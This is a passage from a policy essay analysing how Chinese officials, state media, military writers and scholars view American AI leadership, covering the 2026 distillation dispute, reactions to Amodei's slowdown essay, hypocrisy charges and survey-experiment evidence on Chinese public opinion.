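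The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, considers the proposals familiar and thinks the new organization is meant to rival Western institutions. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the speech, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China similarly sees an attempt to draw developing countries towards Chinese technology, but she wants to see a broader membership before she believes it is working. Both are probably right about the motive. China is short of advanced chips, so it would gain more than most countries from the removal of technology barriers, and making decisions by consensus would let it block rules it disliked.

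The proposals have substance even though they serve China's interests. In all these texts, Beijing objects to monopoly and denial of access, which is slightly different from objecting that American companies are ahead. If the United States kept the best models but sold China chips and gave it an equal vote on the rules, that would meet most of the published complaints, but it would also remove most of what the American planners mean by leadership.

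### The exchange of September 2026

Chinese state media were writing about Anthropic well before Amodei called for a slowdown. In June, the US government told the company to suspend foreigners' access to two of its most advanced models. Wang and Zhang (2026) compared the order to Cold War tactics in *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI*, an article for the state newspaper China Daily. They reported that Anthropic took the models offline everywhere because it could not practically check its users' nationality. On 30 August, Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster, opened an article about Anthropic with Amodei's promises of cured diseases and doubled lifespans.

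A few days before the essay, three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation. China's commerce ministry replied that the claims were groundless, that many AI companies use distillation, and that the United States wanted to monopolize the industry. *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, covers this dispute and the one that followed.

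Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that, besides the slowdown and the chip restrictions, he wanted Washington to act against smuggling and against Chinese use of data centres abroad. Stan adds that the commerce ministry criticised the essay as well.

The Global Times, a tabloid that belongs to the Party's main newspaper, the People's Daily, answered on Sunday. Its editorial writers allowed that the essay might look like a rational statement about safety, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026), but called it a "Cold War playbook" all the same. ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026), a report from Paraguay, gives the fullest account of their argument. Amodei, they wrote, wants first to strangle Chinese AI so that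 the gap widens, and only then to negotiate a slowdown with Beijing. They listed three measures as his hidden agenda:

- a ban on selling China powerful chips and the machines that make them
- action against distillation
- tighter security at AI companies, so that nobody can steal the *weights*, the internal numbers that a model learns in training and that anyone would need in order to copy it

This is a fair summary of what Amodei asked for. He openly proposed restrictions now and negotiation later, from a wider lead, which is the wrong order for a commitment problem. The newspaper is less fair about his purpose. NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* quotes the newspaper's claim that he aimed to protect American "monopolistic hegemony" and shut China out of global AI governance, but Amodei had proposed agreements with China. The newspaper also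 warned that excluding China would raise the risk of losing control of AI, using his own safety argument against him.

The foreign ministry was milder. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, told reporters on Monday, ten days before Xi was due to meet Trump in Washington, that everyone should work together on AI, and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. The ministry became milder still after that meeting. Trump had begun calling AI "super intelligence", and on 26 September the ministry said it "attaches importance" to his choice of words, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). Edemilson Paraná's *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), a foreign contributor's article in the state magazine Beijing Review, reported that the two presidents wanted their countries to use their respective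 strengths "rather than guard against each other".

Comparing the tabloid on 13 September with the ministry on 26 September would exaggerate this change, because state newspapers are usually blunter than diplomats. The ministry's own language went from a general complaint about fearmongering to a polite remark about vocabulary in twelve days. The balance of power in AI can hardly have changed in that time, so the softer wording probably reflects the summit rather than a new estimate of the danger.

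The exchange also shows how easily Chinese readers could mistake a company's views for American policy. On the Sunday of the editorial, Trump told reporters that he wanted to keep America's lead. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had warned that nothing else would matter if Beijing got ahead. Fudan University's centre for AI governance, in Shanghai, had already linked company and government actions in its account of the weeks around the May 2026 summit. It presents a White House memorandum on distillation, a bill in Congress on chipmaking equipment and Anthropic's paper on 2028 as parts of the same story, which does not show that Anthropic and the administration disagree about a good deal.

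Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that Beijing's obvious question is this: if Washington wants help with safety while it restricts China's computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

### What military writers learned from the United States

Most of the texts so far were written with foreign readers in mind. Chinese military journals are useful because their contributors write mainly for one another. Jinghan Zeng's *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* examines 140 articles from 1988 to 2022. Zeng selected every article in CNKI, China's largest academic database, with both "intelligent" and "military" in its title. Most of the writers are officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics, many of them at military institutes. Zeng reviewed all the articles, which run to more than 800,000 characters, and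 used software to count words.

Ninety of the 140 articles (64%) mention the United States. It comes up more often than all other countries combined, including Russia, Japan and Israel. Zeng's search terms had nothing to do with the United States, so the way he chose the articles did not produce this result.

In the first article, from 1988, Qian Xiaojiang described American software for helping commanders make decisions and thought China should feel some urgency about it. Few others wrote on the subject until 2015. Interest rose quickly after the Pentagon announced, in late 2014, its "Third Offset" strategy, a plan to keep America's military edge through new technology, including AI. Wang Li, who worked for a state-owned defence electronics company, concluded that the Americans were trying to widen the gap and that "being backward means being under the control of others".

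In 2016, AlphaGo, a program from the Google-owned London company DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go. The program had no military purpose, but Chinese military writers discussed it alongside the Pentagon's projects as another sign of American strength. The most cited and most downloaded of the 140 articles analyses how AlphaGo works and how an army might use it. A military research fund paid for part of the work. Hu Xiaofeng of the National Defence University, who co-wrote the article, wrote elsewhere that AlphaGo and Deep Green, a Pentagon research programme on battlefield decisions, had both been an inspiration.

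Hu's reasoning is close to the idea of a decisive strategic advantage. He argued that a backward army can catch up in machinery by buying new equipment, and in information networks gradually, but that with intelligent systems, "once we can't catch up, we may never catch up", because a war might come first. He published this in 2016, years before American companies were announcing that they used their models to help build the next ones.

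Yet Zeng finds Hu and the others calling for more research, more state support and closer study of foreign armies. He reports no proposals to sabotage American projects or to use force before it is too late, but such proposals could hardly be published in an open journal, so their absence is weak evidence that nobody favors them. The writers' recommendations are closer to hurried deployment, the mildest of the risky responses listed in the last section. Two of them, Li Hao and Du Yanbo, warned of that danger in 2022, writing that adopting AI based on vague expectations could bring the army "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder", but such caution is rare in the sample.

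Chinese planners also copied the American policies they feared. When the White House published two reports on AI in 2016, many Chinese strategists concluded that Washington had made AI a national strategy. China published its own national plan in July 2017, and some foreign analysts found it strikingly similar to the American documents. Zeng is hopeful that if Chinese planners imitate American practice so closely, the United States could influence them by adopting careful rules for its own military AI. But they would be equally likely to imitate careless rules.

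American writers in these years worried that China had already won the AI race or soon would, while Chinese writers worried about how to narrow the gap with the United States. Some thought China also trailed Israel and Russia in putting AI to practical use. Experts in each country were frightened by a view of the other country that its own experts did not share.

The 140 articles are limited evidence of the Chinese leadership's views. Zeng points out that they are all open sources and do not represent the military's official position. People who write about military AI tend to believe in it, and an engineer whose institute wants funding has reason to stress how far ahead the Americans are. The title search will also have missed articles that refer to "war" or "combat" instead of "military". The sample stops in 2022, so it can't show how officers reacted to ChatGPT and its successors, the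 later tightening of chip controls, or a model that breaks into computer networks on its own.

### Whether time is on China's side

A government has a motive for preventive action only if it expects its position to get worse, and Chinese experts disagree about whether China's will. *The struggle for the global order*, from Chatham House, a foreign affairs institute in London, divides these experts into three schools according to their view of American decline.

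The "international pessimists" think American power will last. They include Yan Xuetong of Tsinghua University, who says American decline is only relative and may not go as China expects, and Zhu Feng of Nanjing University, who advises the government. They travel to the West and urge China's leaders to be measured. The "cautious optimists" work at think tanks tied to the government, such as the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, which is affiliated with the security apparatus. They see steady American decline but expect the rivalry to last. Chen Wenxin, who runs American studies there, describes a "strategic stalemate" that could become the basis for coexistence or break down. The "ultra optimists" think China will simply outcompete the United States. Most are not specialists on America. One of them, Zhang Weiwei of Fudan University, has millions of followers online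 and lectured the Politburo in 2021 about presenting China to the world.

Chatham House can't tell which school has the most influence on policy, and thinks all three have some. None of them gives China much reason for a desperate act, since China can wait if America is declining and has reason to be cautious if American power will last. But powerful AI could undermine the reasoning of the optimists, who expect American decline. A leader who had counted on twenty years of gradual decline, and then came to believe that AI would reverse it in three, would face the kind of sudden loss of prospects that is dangerous according to Powell's theory. The optimists would have to change their minds the most, and they are also the people closest to the security services or best known to the public.

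So far, those who write about AI in these terms seem confident. Di Dongsheng is deputy dean of international studies at Renmin University and often talks to officials, including those at the planning agency behind the July 2026 cooperation plan. In his September 2025 essay *China's AI Strategy*, he writes that the United States has a slight lead, with China close behind. He thinks that American chip sanctions backfired by giving China a reason to build its own supply chain, and that the two sides have reached a stalemate in chips. He also writes that China could go on the counterattack within five years, while the slow growth of America's electricity supply will limit American computing power.

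Di expects the contest to be decided among the more than six billion people who live outside China and the United States. Their data and payments will benefit whichever AI they use. He recommends using state subsidies, financial support and diplomatic pressure to win those markets with a "land-grabbing" mentality, even at a loss, and he includes military systems among the products to sell. Xi uses much more generous language when he offers AI to the same countries, describing it as a public good. Di doesn't speak for the government and may not have influenced its plan, but his essay shows how somebody close to officials can describe a similar policy when writing for other Chinese readers.

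Li Wei, also at Renmin, is less sure that self-reliance will work. According to Chatham House, he warns that innovation needs foreign talent and market investment, and that neither an isolated economy nor the state alone can produce it. If he is right, the export controls do more harm than Di admits.

### Doubts about superintelligence

Di is unusually direct about superintelligence. He writes that Americans pursue it as Daoists once pursued immortality, hoping that a general model will have a moment of enlightenment and become godlike. He describes the strategic argument, in which a machine improves itself faster and faster until its owner can crush a rival from a higher technological level, but he doesn't think this will happen. The singularity, the point at which machines pass human abilities and pull away, "may never arrive", and AI may keep approaching it without getting there. He thinks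 the American AI boom is a bubble that will burst by about 2030. China, by contrast, follows what its government calls "AI plus", which means using AI in mines, ports, hospitals and factories, where it earns money now.

Some foreign scholars accept this contrast. Ó hÉigeartaigh argues in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* that China's strategy serves long-term development goals and that American companies are the ones racing. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group recalls in DigiChina that when Chinese models lagged, decision makers thought regulating applications was enough and did not see extinction from AI as imminent.

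The claim needs qualifying, because some Chinese laboratories may be racing while the government is not. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, list Alibaba among the established companies that aim at superintelligence, and cite its chief executive's statement that human-level AI is now the company's primary objective. Di himself admits that DeepSeek, China's best-known AI laboratory, is following the Americans into general-purpose AI.

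The official view showed signs of shifting in 2026. In his July speech, Xi asked how people would "get along with thinking machines" and called for measures to "forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies points out that this is his first known reference to loss of control of AI in particular. In January he had raised the risk about future technologies in general. In September, the Associated Press quoted a recent article in which the minister of state security called for faster work on a system to manage AI risks. Fudan University's centre summarised in detail Anthropic's report on self-improving AI, including its warning that progress might outrun governments' ability to intervene. The centre didn't necessarily endorse that argument, but Chinese policy experts are clearly aware of it.

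Some people inside Chinese laboratories also take the prospect of superhuman AI seriously. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, that went viral in China in September. Liu writes *kernels*, the low-level code that makes chips run AI efficiently, and expects AI to match him at this within six months or a year. He also considers how humans might live alongside machines with superhuman abilities. He says he continues his work only because rivals would build the same systems if he stopped.

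Most of this evidence concerns the danger that people lose control of AI, whereas the fear behind preventive action is that Americans will stay in control of it. Arcesati can't tell from the speech whether Chinese leaders worry, as Western researchers do, about machines with goals of their own. An essay published the day before in the Party's main theoretical journal seemed to use human control in a wider sense, to mean preserving human judgement and power. Lu sees a shift in posture but thinks it may be opportunistic, because a country whose models are nearing the best has to show foreign customers that it takes safety seriously.

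Amadori and colleagues describe a "dominance doctrine" with three steps. AI that does AI research gives the leader an insurmountable lead, the leader turns that lead into overwhelming military power, and it can then neutralise its rivals. Chinese writers discuss the first step, and ten years ago Hu said something similar to the second. But none of the officials and scholars discussed here says publicly that they expect the United States to complete all three. Di describes the whole sequence but rejects it.

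They can easily find the idea. Amadori and colleagues quote Amodei's hope in 2024 that the democracies' advantage might lead to an "eternal 1991". He meant a world in which democracy had prevailed, but for the Chinese Communist Party, 1991 is the year the Soviet Communist Party lost power and the Soviet Union dissolved.

### Mistrust and accidents

Xiao Qian, who works on AI governance at Tsinghua University, is more concerned that the rivalry could turn dangerous through misunderstanding than through belief in superintelligence. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao argues that talk of a race encourages each government to see the other's precautions as offensive moves. AI makes this worse because its failures can look deliberate. If a malfunctioning system disrupted a network, the victim could mistake the disruption for a coordinated attack, and would have little time to find the real cause because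 such systems act so quickly.

She doubts that a grand agreement is possible now and suggests smaller steps: technical exchanges on testing, joint exercises on system failures, a shared vocabulary, and a way to communicate when nobody knows who caused an incident. In a related argument in Beijing Review, Paraná says that American restrictions push China towards self-reliance and that Chinese progress then persuades Washington to restrict more, so escalation can happen without either government wanting it.

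Both articles are in English and suit Beijing, which would like Americans to stop talking about winning, but they could still be right. The danger Xiao describes could arise without anyone believing in superintelligence or deciding to attack, so the evidence that Chinese leaders are calm about the race offers little reassurance.

### Fear or useful rhetoric

These texts may reflect a sincere fear among Chinese leaders that the United States is trying to keep their country weak. Chinese leaders may also make accusations of containment because these rally the public, appeal to developing countries and put pressure on Washington to sell chips. Chatham House observes that they sometimes turn up their rhetoric to blame the United States for China's own troubles. Both explanations could be true, since people often believe claims that serve their interests.

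Global Times' *US 'China AI threat' narrative is a recycled tech containment strategy* (2025) made much the same charge eighteen months before Amodei's essay, and ABC Color notes that Beijing answers criticism of its military spending in the same way. A response that fits every American complaint contains little information about AI. But the charge had some basis each time. Global Times was writing the day after Washington added 80 companies to its export blacklist. Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), an interview on a nationalist news site, traces US pressure through three administrations, from the first measures against the telecoms company Huawei to reports that Trump's officials had considered banning Chinese models. Chinese editors can also find real examples of Americans talking about domination. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington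 an AI race* quotes Alex Karp, the head of the defence software company Palantir, as saying "We have to dominate".

Private and specialist writing is better evidence because it has less propaganda value. Zeng's military authors were anxious about the United States years before AI became a diplomatic dispute. In his personal post, Liu writes that he especially doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. He works for a competitor, but his distrust is unlikely to be a government message. He also breaks off a remark about communism because he fears the censors won't pass it, so even frank texts may leave a lot out. Foreign readers also see only a selection, because translators choose the essays that seem striking.

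China's willingness to give up chips is better evidence of its thinking than its officials' statements. Di mentions that China officially rejected the weakened chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. If Chinese leaders believed that computing power would decide the contest within two or three years, rejecting chips would be reckless. It makes more sense for a government that expects a long competition and fears depending on American suppliers. Other explanations are possible, such as worry about hidden features in the chips, but the decision is hard to reconcile with panic about superintelligence.

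Much of the Chinese elite therefore probably does believe that the United States is trying to contain China, whatever use the government also makes of that belief. The evidence that leaders expect a decisive American breakthrough is weak. They seem to think that the United States would probably use such a breakthrough against China, but that a breakthrough is unlikely, or at least far off. In the last section's worked example, *x* is the chance of hostile use multiplied by the chance of a breakthrough, and China fights if *x* is above 0.26 when its loss from war is 1, or above 0.44 when the loss is 2. A leader who put the chance of hostile use at 80% would therefore choose to fight once he put the chance of a breakthrough above about one in three (0.26/0.8) at the smaller loss, or above 55% (0.44/0.8) at the larger. Since he already distrusts Washington that much, he would only have to change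 his mind about the chance of a breakthrough, and a dramatic demonstration of self-improving AI could make him do so.

Certain developments would suggest that this was happening:

- Beijing moves money and chips away from "AI plus" and concentrates them in one or two laboratories working on the most advanced models.
- Chinese military journals begin to discuss how to protect nuclear forces from an enemy with far better AI, or how close particular American laboratories are to automating their research.
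- Chinese negotiators offer to accept inspection in return for limits on American laboratories, while the chip controls are still in place.
- Washington relaxes the controls and Beijing goes on asking for those limits. A government that had complained of containment mainly to obtain chips would lose interest once it had them, while one that feared American superintelligence would still want the laboratories to slow down.

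## The charge of hypocrisy, and what surveys and experiments show

What Chinese leaders expect the United States to do with a decisive lead in AI depends partly on whether they think it follows the rules it sets for others. Chinese officials and state media often write that it does not, and they usually call this "double standards". *Perceived hypocrisy* is the belief that a state demands of others what it does not do itself, whether or not the belief is fair. Four such complaints, about chips, military AI, copying, and hacking, are relevant to a US-led order after advanced AI. Some have a much better basis than others.

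### Four complaints and the American answers

The complaint is that Washington wants China's help with AI safety while denying it the chips that advanced AI needs. China's commerce ministry touched on both points in a statement of 9 September 2026. According to a report by the state news agency Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson accused the United States of seeking a "computing power monopoly" and also offered to discuss AI risks on the basis of "equality, mutual benefit and win-win cooperation".

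American supporters of the controls see no contradiction, because rivals can cooperate against a shared danger without arming each other. Washington signed arms control treaties with Moscow while it kept up an embargo on advanced technology for the Soviet bloc. But those treaties limited both sides' weapons, while chip controls help decide who is ahead in the technology under negotiation. China therefore has more reason than Moscow had to suspect that safety talks would confirm its second place. China also restricts exports of its own rare earths, which weakens its objection to export controls. Lizzi Lee, quoted in the last section, also told the Los Angeles Times that each country wants to be sure the other "cannot establish a tech chokepoint" over it.

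The complaint about military AI is that Americans warn of Chinese weapons while building their own. Global Times' *What is behind the rise of 'China AI threat' narrative* (2025), a column by a senior editor at the People's Daily, presents the warnings as a sign of America's aggressive intentions. The columnist calls China "clearly a defensive power" that uses AI for healthcare, supply chains and self-driving cars, and compares today's controls with CoCom, the Cold War committee that the United States and its allies used to withhold technology from communist countries, including China.

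American officials are open about their military AI and answer that it deters attack and that they accept rules for it, such as the declaration on responsible military use that the State Department issued in 2023 and that China has not endorsed. The column is right about what the United States is doing but misleading about China. Chinese officers and defence engineers have spent years urging their own army to adopt AI, as Zeng's 140 articles show, and Di Dongsheng wants China to sell military AI abroad.

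The September dispute over distillation is more complicated. On 8 September, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US government's cybersecurity agency accused companies including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distillation, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that the agencies dated the practice to "at least late 2024". They described companies sending requests through several routes to get unauthorized access, and buying premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share. They also thought the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the practice, which is a much weaker claim than that it ordered it.

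The commerce ministry answered the next day with the statement that also offered talks. In the National Law Review translation, it makes three arguments:

- American companies' own reports say that they have extensively distilled Chinese models, yet Washington calls distillation an attack only when Chinese companies do it.
- The US government is using its security agencies to protect the commercial interests of a few companies.
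- Some of those companies put unfair terms in their user agreements, including broad geographical restrictions, and the accusations help to justify those terms.

The American case depends on whether a model's developer has given permission. Chinese companies publish many of their models for others to download and build on, while the American companies sell access under terms that forbid using the answers to train a rival model. Using a published model is therefore different from using borrowed accounts to get around a ban, even if the technique is the same. The ministry mostly leaves this difference out of its argument about double standards.

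The ministry's complaint about user agreements is stronger. Chinese developers cannot buy lawful access if the seller excludes their country, and in June the US government had told Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two models. However, Beijing also keeps American chatbots out of its market unless the government approves them. The ministry did not mention that American laboratories trained their models on huge amounts of other people's writing without asking, which is perhaps the most awkward fact for the American side. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

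Both governments weakened their own arguments that week. China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and then defended distillation as a way for models to learn from one another, while Mao Ning of the foreign ministry attributed China's progress to "technological self-reliance". US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, quoted by AP, said that because the Chinese distill American models, "they can never get ahead of us". If he is right, distillation narrows the American lead but cannot end it, and is less of a threat than the agencies suggested.

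The complaint about hacking is older than the dispute over AI. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked showed that the US National Security Agency had broken into Huawei's networks, and in October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security accused the agency of breaking into the centre that keeps China's official time. American officials usually reply that every large state spies on other governments, but that China also steals commercial secrets for its companies and keeps hidden access to American water, power and transport systems so that it can disrupt them in a war. China denies this. The complaint is accurate in that the United States does hack. The main disagreement is over which kinds of hacking are acceptable, and China has little reason to accept a distinction that the United States has drawn to suit its own practices.

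### Why hypocrisy might matter

Chinese leaders might treat hypocrisy as evidence of what the United States intends, resent it as an injustice, or use it to rally support.

Hypocrisy is evidence of hostile intent only if a well-meaning United States would be less likely to show it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a Chinese leader thinks the United States is equally likely to use or not use an AI breakthrough against China. The leader then sees a double standard, which a hostile United States would apply 90% of the time and a well-meaning one 60%. The leader's estimate of hostile use should rise from 50% to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.30), or 60%. In the earlier worked example, a rise of that size can be enough to lead China to fight. But a leader who thinks all great powers behave like this would expect a well-meaning United States to apply the double standard 90% of the time too, so the estimate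 would stay at 50%.

Injustice has a different effect, because people sometimes refuse an unfair offer even when refusing leaves them worse off. In the *ultimatum game*, a standard laboratory experiment, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. Many people turn down small shares. A Chinese leader with similar feelings might reject inspections that applied only to Chinese laboratories, even if accepting them would bring China chips and medicine.

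People who feel no resentment can still use the charge of hypocrisy to rally support, as they can with the charge of containment. It may even work on Americans. *Call Me By Your Name* (Gruffydd-Jones, 2025) cites research by Chow and Levin which found that reminding Americans of their own country's human rights violations made them less critical of other states.

These possibilities call for different American responses. If Beijing sees hypocrisy as evidence of hostility, Washington would have to act in ways a hostile government would not. If Beijing objects to the unfairness itself, equal obligations might be enough. If Beijing uses the charge to rally support, the complaints will continue whatever Washington does.

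### What happens when Americans criticise China

The closest controlled evidence comes from experiments on human rights, where Beijing also accuses Washington of double standards. Jamie Gruffydd-Jones surveyed 1,200 Chinese people online in February 2016. A control group read nothing. The others read that a spokeswoman had criticised the state of women's rights in China and said the government must improve them. Some were told she was from the United States, and the rest that she was from the African Union.

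Only the American version of the criticism had an effect, although the wording was identical. *Citizens and Condemnation* (Gruffydd-Jones 2018) reports that it reduced the share of people who agreed that women's rights in China were "not good enough" by about 6.6 percentage points, and the share willing to sign a petition for better rights by about 7.7 points. The effect was larger among people with more national pride.

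The evidence does not favour hypocrisy as the explanation for the backlash against American criticism, though it seems an obvious one. In interviews with 100 people that spring, many said Americans would say such things only to attack China. Many also called the African Union hypocritical, given gender inequality in Africa, yet its criticism had produced no backlash in the survey. The people who reacted against the American criticism were mainly those who distrusted US policy towards China, and on the whole they did not dislike the United States.

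Suspicion of hostile intent fits these results better than anger at double standards does. If Chinese readers respond to AI proposals in the same way, a proposal from Washington could fail even if the same wording from a neutral country would succeed.

Near the end of the survey, Gruffydd-Jones told those who had read the criticism that the spokeswoman blamed the Chinese government and not the Chinese people. When they answered the question about women's rights again, the backlash had disappeared. This is weaker evidence than the main result, because everyone who had read the criticism was told the same thing, with no group told something different for comparison. Still, it suggests that Anthropic's distinction between the Chinese people and their political system could avoid offending the public, even if it cannot reassure the Party.

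The Party seems to understand that some foreign criticism is useful to it. Gruffydd-Jones found 228 instances of foreign pressure over human rights in the People's Daily between 1979 and 2011. The newspaper reported about five times as much American criticism in the four weeks after a serious incident between China and the United States as at other times, and it reported less after Chinese leaders visited America.

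The later study tests what happens when Chinese people read about American failings. In 2019, 974 people online read a paragraph about discrimination against minorities in the United States, a similar one about Iran, or a neutral one about minorities around the world. Compared with the neutral paragraph, the one about the United States had these effects:

| What respondents reported | Neutral paragraph | Discrimination in the US |
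|---|---|---|
| A negative view of the United States | 59% | 69% |
| The highest level of patriotism | 66% | 75% |
| Serious discrimination in China (over 50 on a 100-point scale) | 16% | 24% |

A propaganda department would want the results in the first two rows but not those in the last, because reading about American racism also made people more critical of their own country. They became slightly more supportive of protecting Chinese minorities too. A smaller survey of 409 people the year before had suggested similar effects. The paragraph about Iran had weaker effects.

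The timing of the coverage is good evidence that the Party uses the charge to rally support. The People's Daily ran almost twice as many stories about American racism in the four weeks after the United States criticised human rights in China. Gruffydd-Jones also found that issues of the paper that carried such stories were more likely to call the United States a "hegemon" but no more likely to call it an "enemy". The aim therefore seems to be to discredit American leadership more than to prepare people for conflict. Most Chinese rhetoric about AI, with its references to hegemony and monopolies, is of this kind. It may have a similar side effect if articles about American AI surveillance lead Chinese readers to think about surveillance at home.

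### Whether the public would let China back down

Chinese leaders may find it harder to accept American terms after telling the public that those terms are unjust. *Audience costs* are the political damage a leader suffers, at home or abroad, for backing down or breaking a public promise. Xi doesn't face elections, but he could still fear protests, or rivals in the Party who accuse him of weakness.

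Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe looked for such costs with two survey experiments about China's territorial and maritime disputes. One used a hypothetical crisis, and the other reminded people of selected recent events. *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019) reports that people disapproved more of inaction if the government had first explicitly threatened to use force. But people approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that turn out to be empty.

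The commerce ministry's promise of "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acts against Chinese AI companies is close to bluster. The ministry specified no measure or date, so the government could do very little and still claim to have kept its word. A public promise to stop exporting a particular mineral on a particular day would be harder to abandon.

Leaders can also talk the public down. Quek and Johnston (2018), in *Can China Back Down?*, gave Chinese respondents a hypothetical conflict with Japan and tested ways of making a concession more acceptable. The survey took place in 2015, and Quek and Johnston thought Chinese leaders might prefer to keep their options open in a crisis, despite the common view that nationalism forces their hand. Several approaches seemed to reduce the public's hostility:

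- threatening economic sanctions instead of force
- describing China as a peaceful nation
- pointing out what a conflict would cost the economy
- accepting mediation by the United Nations

American military threats, by contrast, made respondents more hostile. If the same is true of AI, Beijing would find it easier to accept limits through the UN than the same limits under an American ultimatum. That is a problem for Goldstein and Salib's proposal to threaten to throttle Chinese AI, although their threat is economic and the experiment's was military. The preference for sanctions over force is only partly reassuring, because a government that calms its public by promising economic retaliation may have to carry it out.

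Dafoe, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes*, studied what happens when leaders call a foreign act a provocation. They used two survey experiments and a quasi-experiment, which compares groups formed by real events rather than by researchers. They argue that such language rallies people around the government, but also that a leader who complains of a provocation and then takes no tough action faces more disapproval than one who never complained.

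This seems to conflict with another of Weiss and Dafoe's findings, that appeals to a shared history of foreign injustice raised approval of diplomacy. Both findings can probably hold, because a leader can use an old injury to argue for patience until the country is stronger, whereas people expect an immediate response to a new provocation. Weiss and Dafoe also found that people approved more of restraint when the government linked it to future success. Beijing could therefore present a limited AI agreement as a way to gain time to catch up. That would be harder in the same month as a campaign about an American "Cold War playbook".

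### Fear on both sides

The security dilemma may also turn the public against accommodation. In *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) ran matching survey experiments in China and the United States. They found signs of the security dilemma in both publics, with especially strong signs among the Chinese respondents. They also tested the common advice to imagine the other side's view, and found that doing so changed people's policy preferences, often towards escalation. According to the University of Hong Kong's summary of the research, this exercise can backfire when people feel that their identity or goals are under threat.

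Americans who sincerely try to imagine how Beijing sees the chip controls may conclude that China is frightened and needs reassurance, or that it is planning to retaliate and the controls should be tighter. Explaining each side's fears to the other, as Xiao Qian recommends, could therefore help experts who are looking for an agreement but make the public more hostile.

Bell and Quek also tried to reduce the sense of threat by prompting people to think about trade between the two countries, nuclear weapons, the difference between offensive and defensive arms, and how each side's fear feeds the other's. None of these prompts easily reduced it, which makes it less likely that hearing Fearon's argument about nuclear weapons would calm people.

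*The Damocles Delusion* finds that people who feel their country is powerful see more threats. The evidence includes surveys of Russian elites, experiments in the United States, and a search of American diplomatic records from the Cold War. If this holds for AI, Amodei's hope that a wider American lead would make Washington relaxed enough to negotiate limits might be mistaken. The finding also complicates the theory of preventive action, in which the declining state is the fearful one, though a leader who sees fewer threats in general can still be alarmed by a specific danger.

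### How far the results apply to Chinese leaders

Most participants in the experiments were Chinese internet users who had agreed to take a survey. In Gruffydd-Jones's samples, they were richer, better educated and more urban than the general population. They were probably also more interested in social questions, since both surveys invited people to give their views on "social attitudes". These are the people most likely to read about an AI dispute, so the bias matters less here than it would in a study of rural opinion.

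Self-censorship is a more serious problem. Researchers in China cannot ask about the most sensitive rights, which is partly why Gruffydd-Jones chose women's rights. The 2019 survey left out direct questions about support for the Party. People may also give the answer they think is safe. That would affect the measured level of support for the government more than the difference between randomly assigned groups, unless reading a paragraph about American criticism makes people more careful.

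None of these experiments involved members of the Politburo. Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and ordinary citizens, and found that political scientists exaggerate how differently the two groups make decisions. Much of the gap in their attitudes comes from elites' personal characteristics, such as age and education, rather than special expertise. This makes the surveys more useful than they first appear, but a legislator or official who agrees to take part in research is still very different from a member of the Standing Committee who has survived Xi's purges.

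Discussion among leaders would not necessarily correct their biases either. In *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making* (2022), Kertzer and three colleagues found that groups were as prone as individuals to several errors that favour conflict. One is *reactive devaluation*, in which people think less of a proposal because a rival made it. That could explain some of the Chinese response to Amodei without any belief in American hypocrisy. Another experiment by Kertzer and colleagues found that groups started with a higher estimate of an opponent's resolve than individuals did, and revised it less when they received new information. If the Standing Committee works like this, American reassurance may come too late if it follows the committee's first discussion of an AI breakthrough.

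Weiss drew on five surveys of Chinese citizens, internet users and elites and found attitudes more hawkish than dovish, with younger people perhaps more hawkish on foreign policy. Internet users and elites were more hawkish still, so studies of the general public may underestimate how hawkish the people near power are. But this does not amount to a public demand for war. In a survey that the Carter Center and Emory University published in 2025, just over half of Chinese respondents agreed that China should not use force over Taiwan under any circumstances.

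These studies concern rights, islands or rivalry in general. None asked Chinese people about an American-led arrangement for AI, so applying their results to one involves some guesswork. Researchers could test the question directly and fairly easily by describing an AI safety agreement to respondents and randomly varying who proposes it, whether the chip controls stay in place, and whether American laboratories accept the same inspections. If equal inspections raised support whoever proposed the agreement, fairness would be the main concern. If only the proposer mattered, Washington would do better to let another party present the plan.

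### What war games can add

War games let researchers study a crisis that has never happened and see how one move leads to another. Games with American or European players give direct evidence of how Western officials and experts would behave. If an American team mistakes a small act of Chinese sabotage for the start of a larger attack, for example, the game has revealed a real danger in the theory of deterrence by sabotage.

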